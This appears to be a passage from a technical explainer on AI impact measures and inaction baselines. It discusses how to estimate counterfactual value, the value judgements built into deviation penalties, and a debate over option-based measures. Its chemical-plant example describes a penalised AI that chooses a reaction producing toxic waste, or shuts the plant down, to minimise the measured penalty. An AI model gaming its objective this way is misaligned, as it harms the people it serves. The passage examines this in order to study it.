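| Orthogonal value | Which course of events is simplest to describe | How bad it would be to lose everything |

Researchers can estimate the no-deployment value by experiment, for example by introducing a system in some hospitals and not in others. They can measure the effect of delegation by letting people do a random share of the tasks alone. Both estimates become harder if the agent affects people outside the trial, or if everyone already depends on it. A simulator can run the comparison world for the inaction baselines, but in the real world researchers can only predict what would have happened.

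Choosing how to measure deviation from an inaction baseline involves a value judgement, even though such baselines seem to need fewer value judgements because they compare states without rating them. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it produces compared with an idle plant. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste but only harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty would eventually make the AI shut the plant down, but would never make it prefer the reaction that produces oxygen.

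Armstrong made a similar point about the red light, noting that running over a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is not. Krakovna replied that a measure based on options can distinguish the two, because a dead pedestrian rules out more possibilities. In the same discussion, Turner agreed that such measures help a lot but thought they would miss some effects. For example, an agent that breaks a vase on the other side of the planet loses almost none of its own options. Whether it is worse to run over pigeons or cats also depends on what people value.

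The orthogonal value needs the most judgement, because nobody can observe a world without any trace of human preferences and ask people to rate it. In the grid example, suppose one person values that world at 0 and another, who thinks losing everything would be far worse, values it at −100. They agree that the baseline value is 7.8 and that the agent that froze the world achieved 4.1. The first will say that the agent went 47% of the way to catastrophe, and the second 3%. Both will agree that it did harm, since that depends only on whether it fell below the baseline value.
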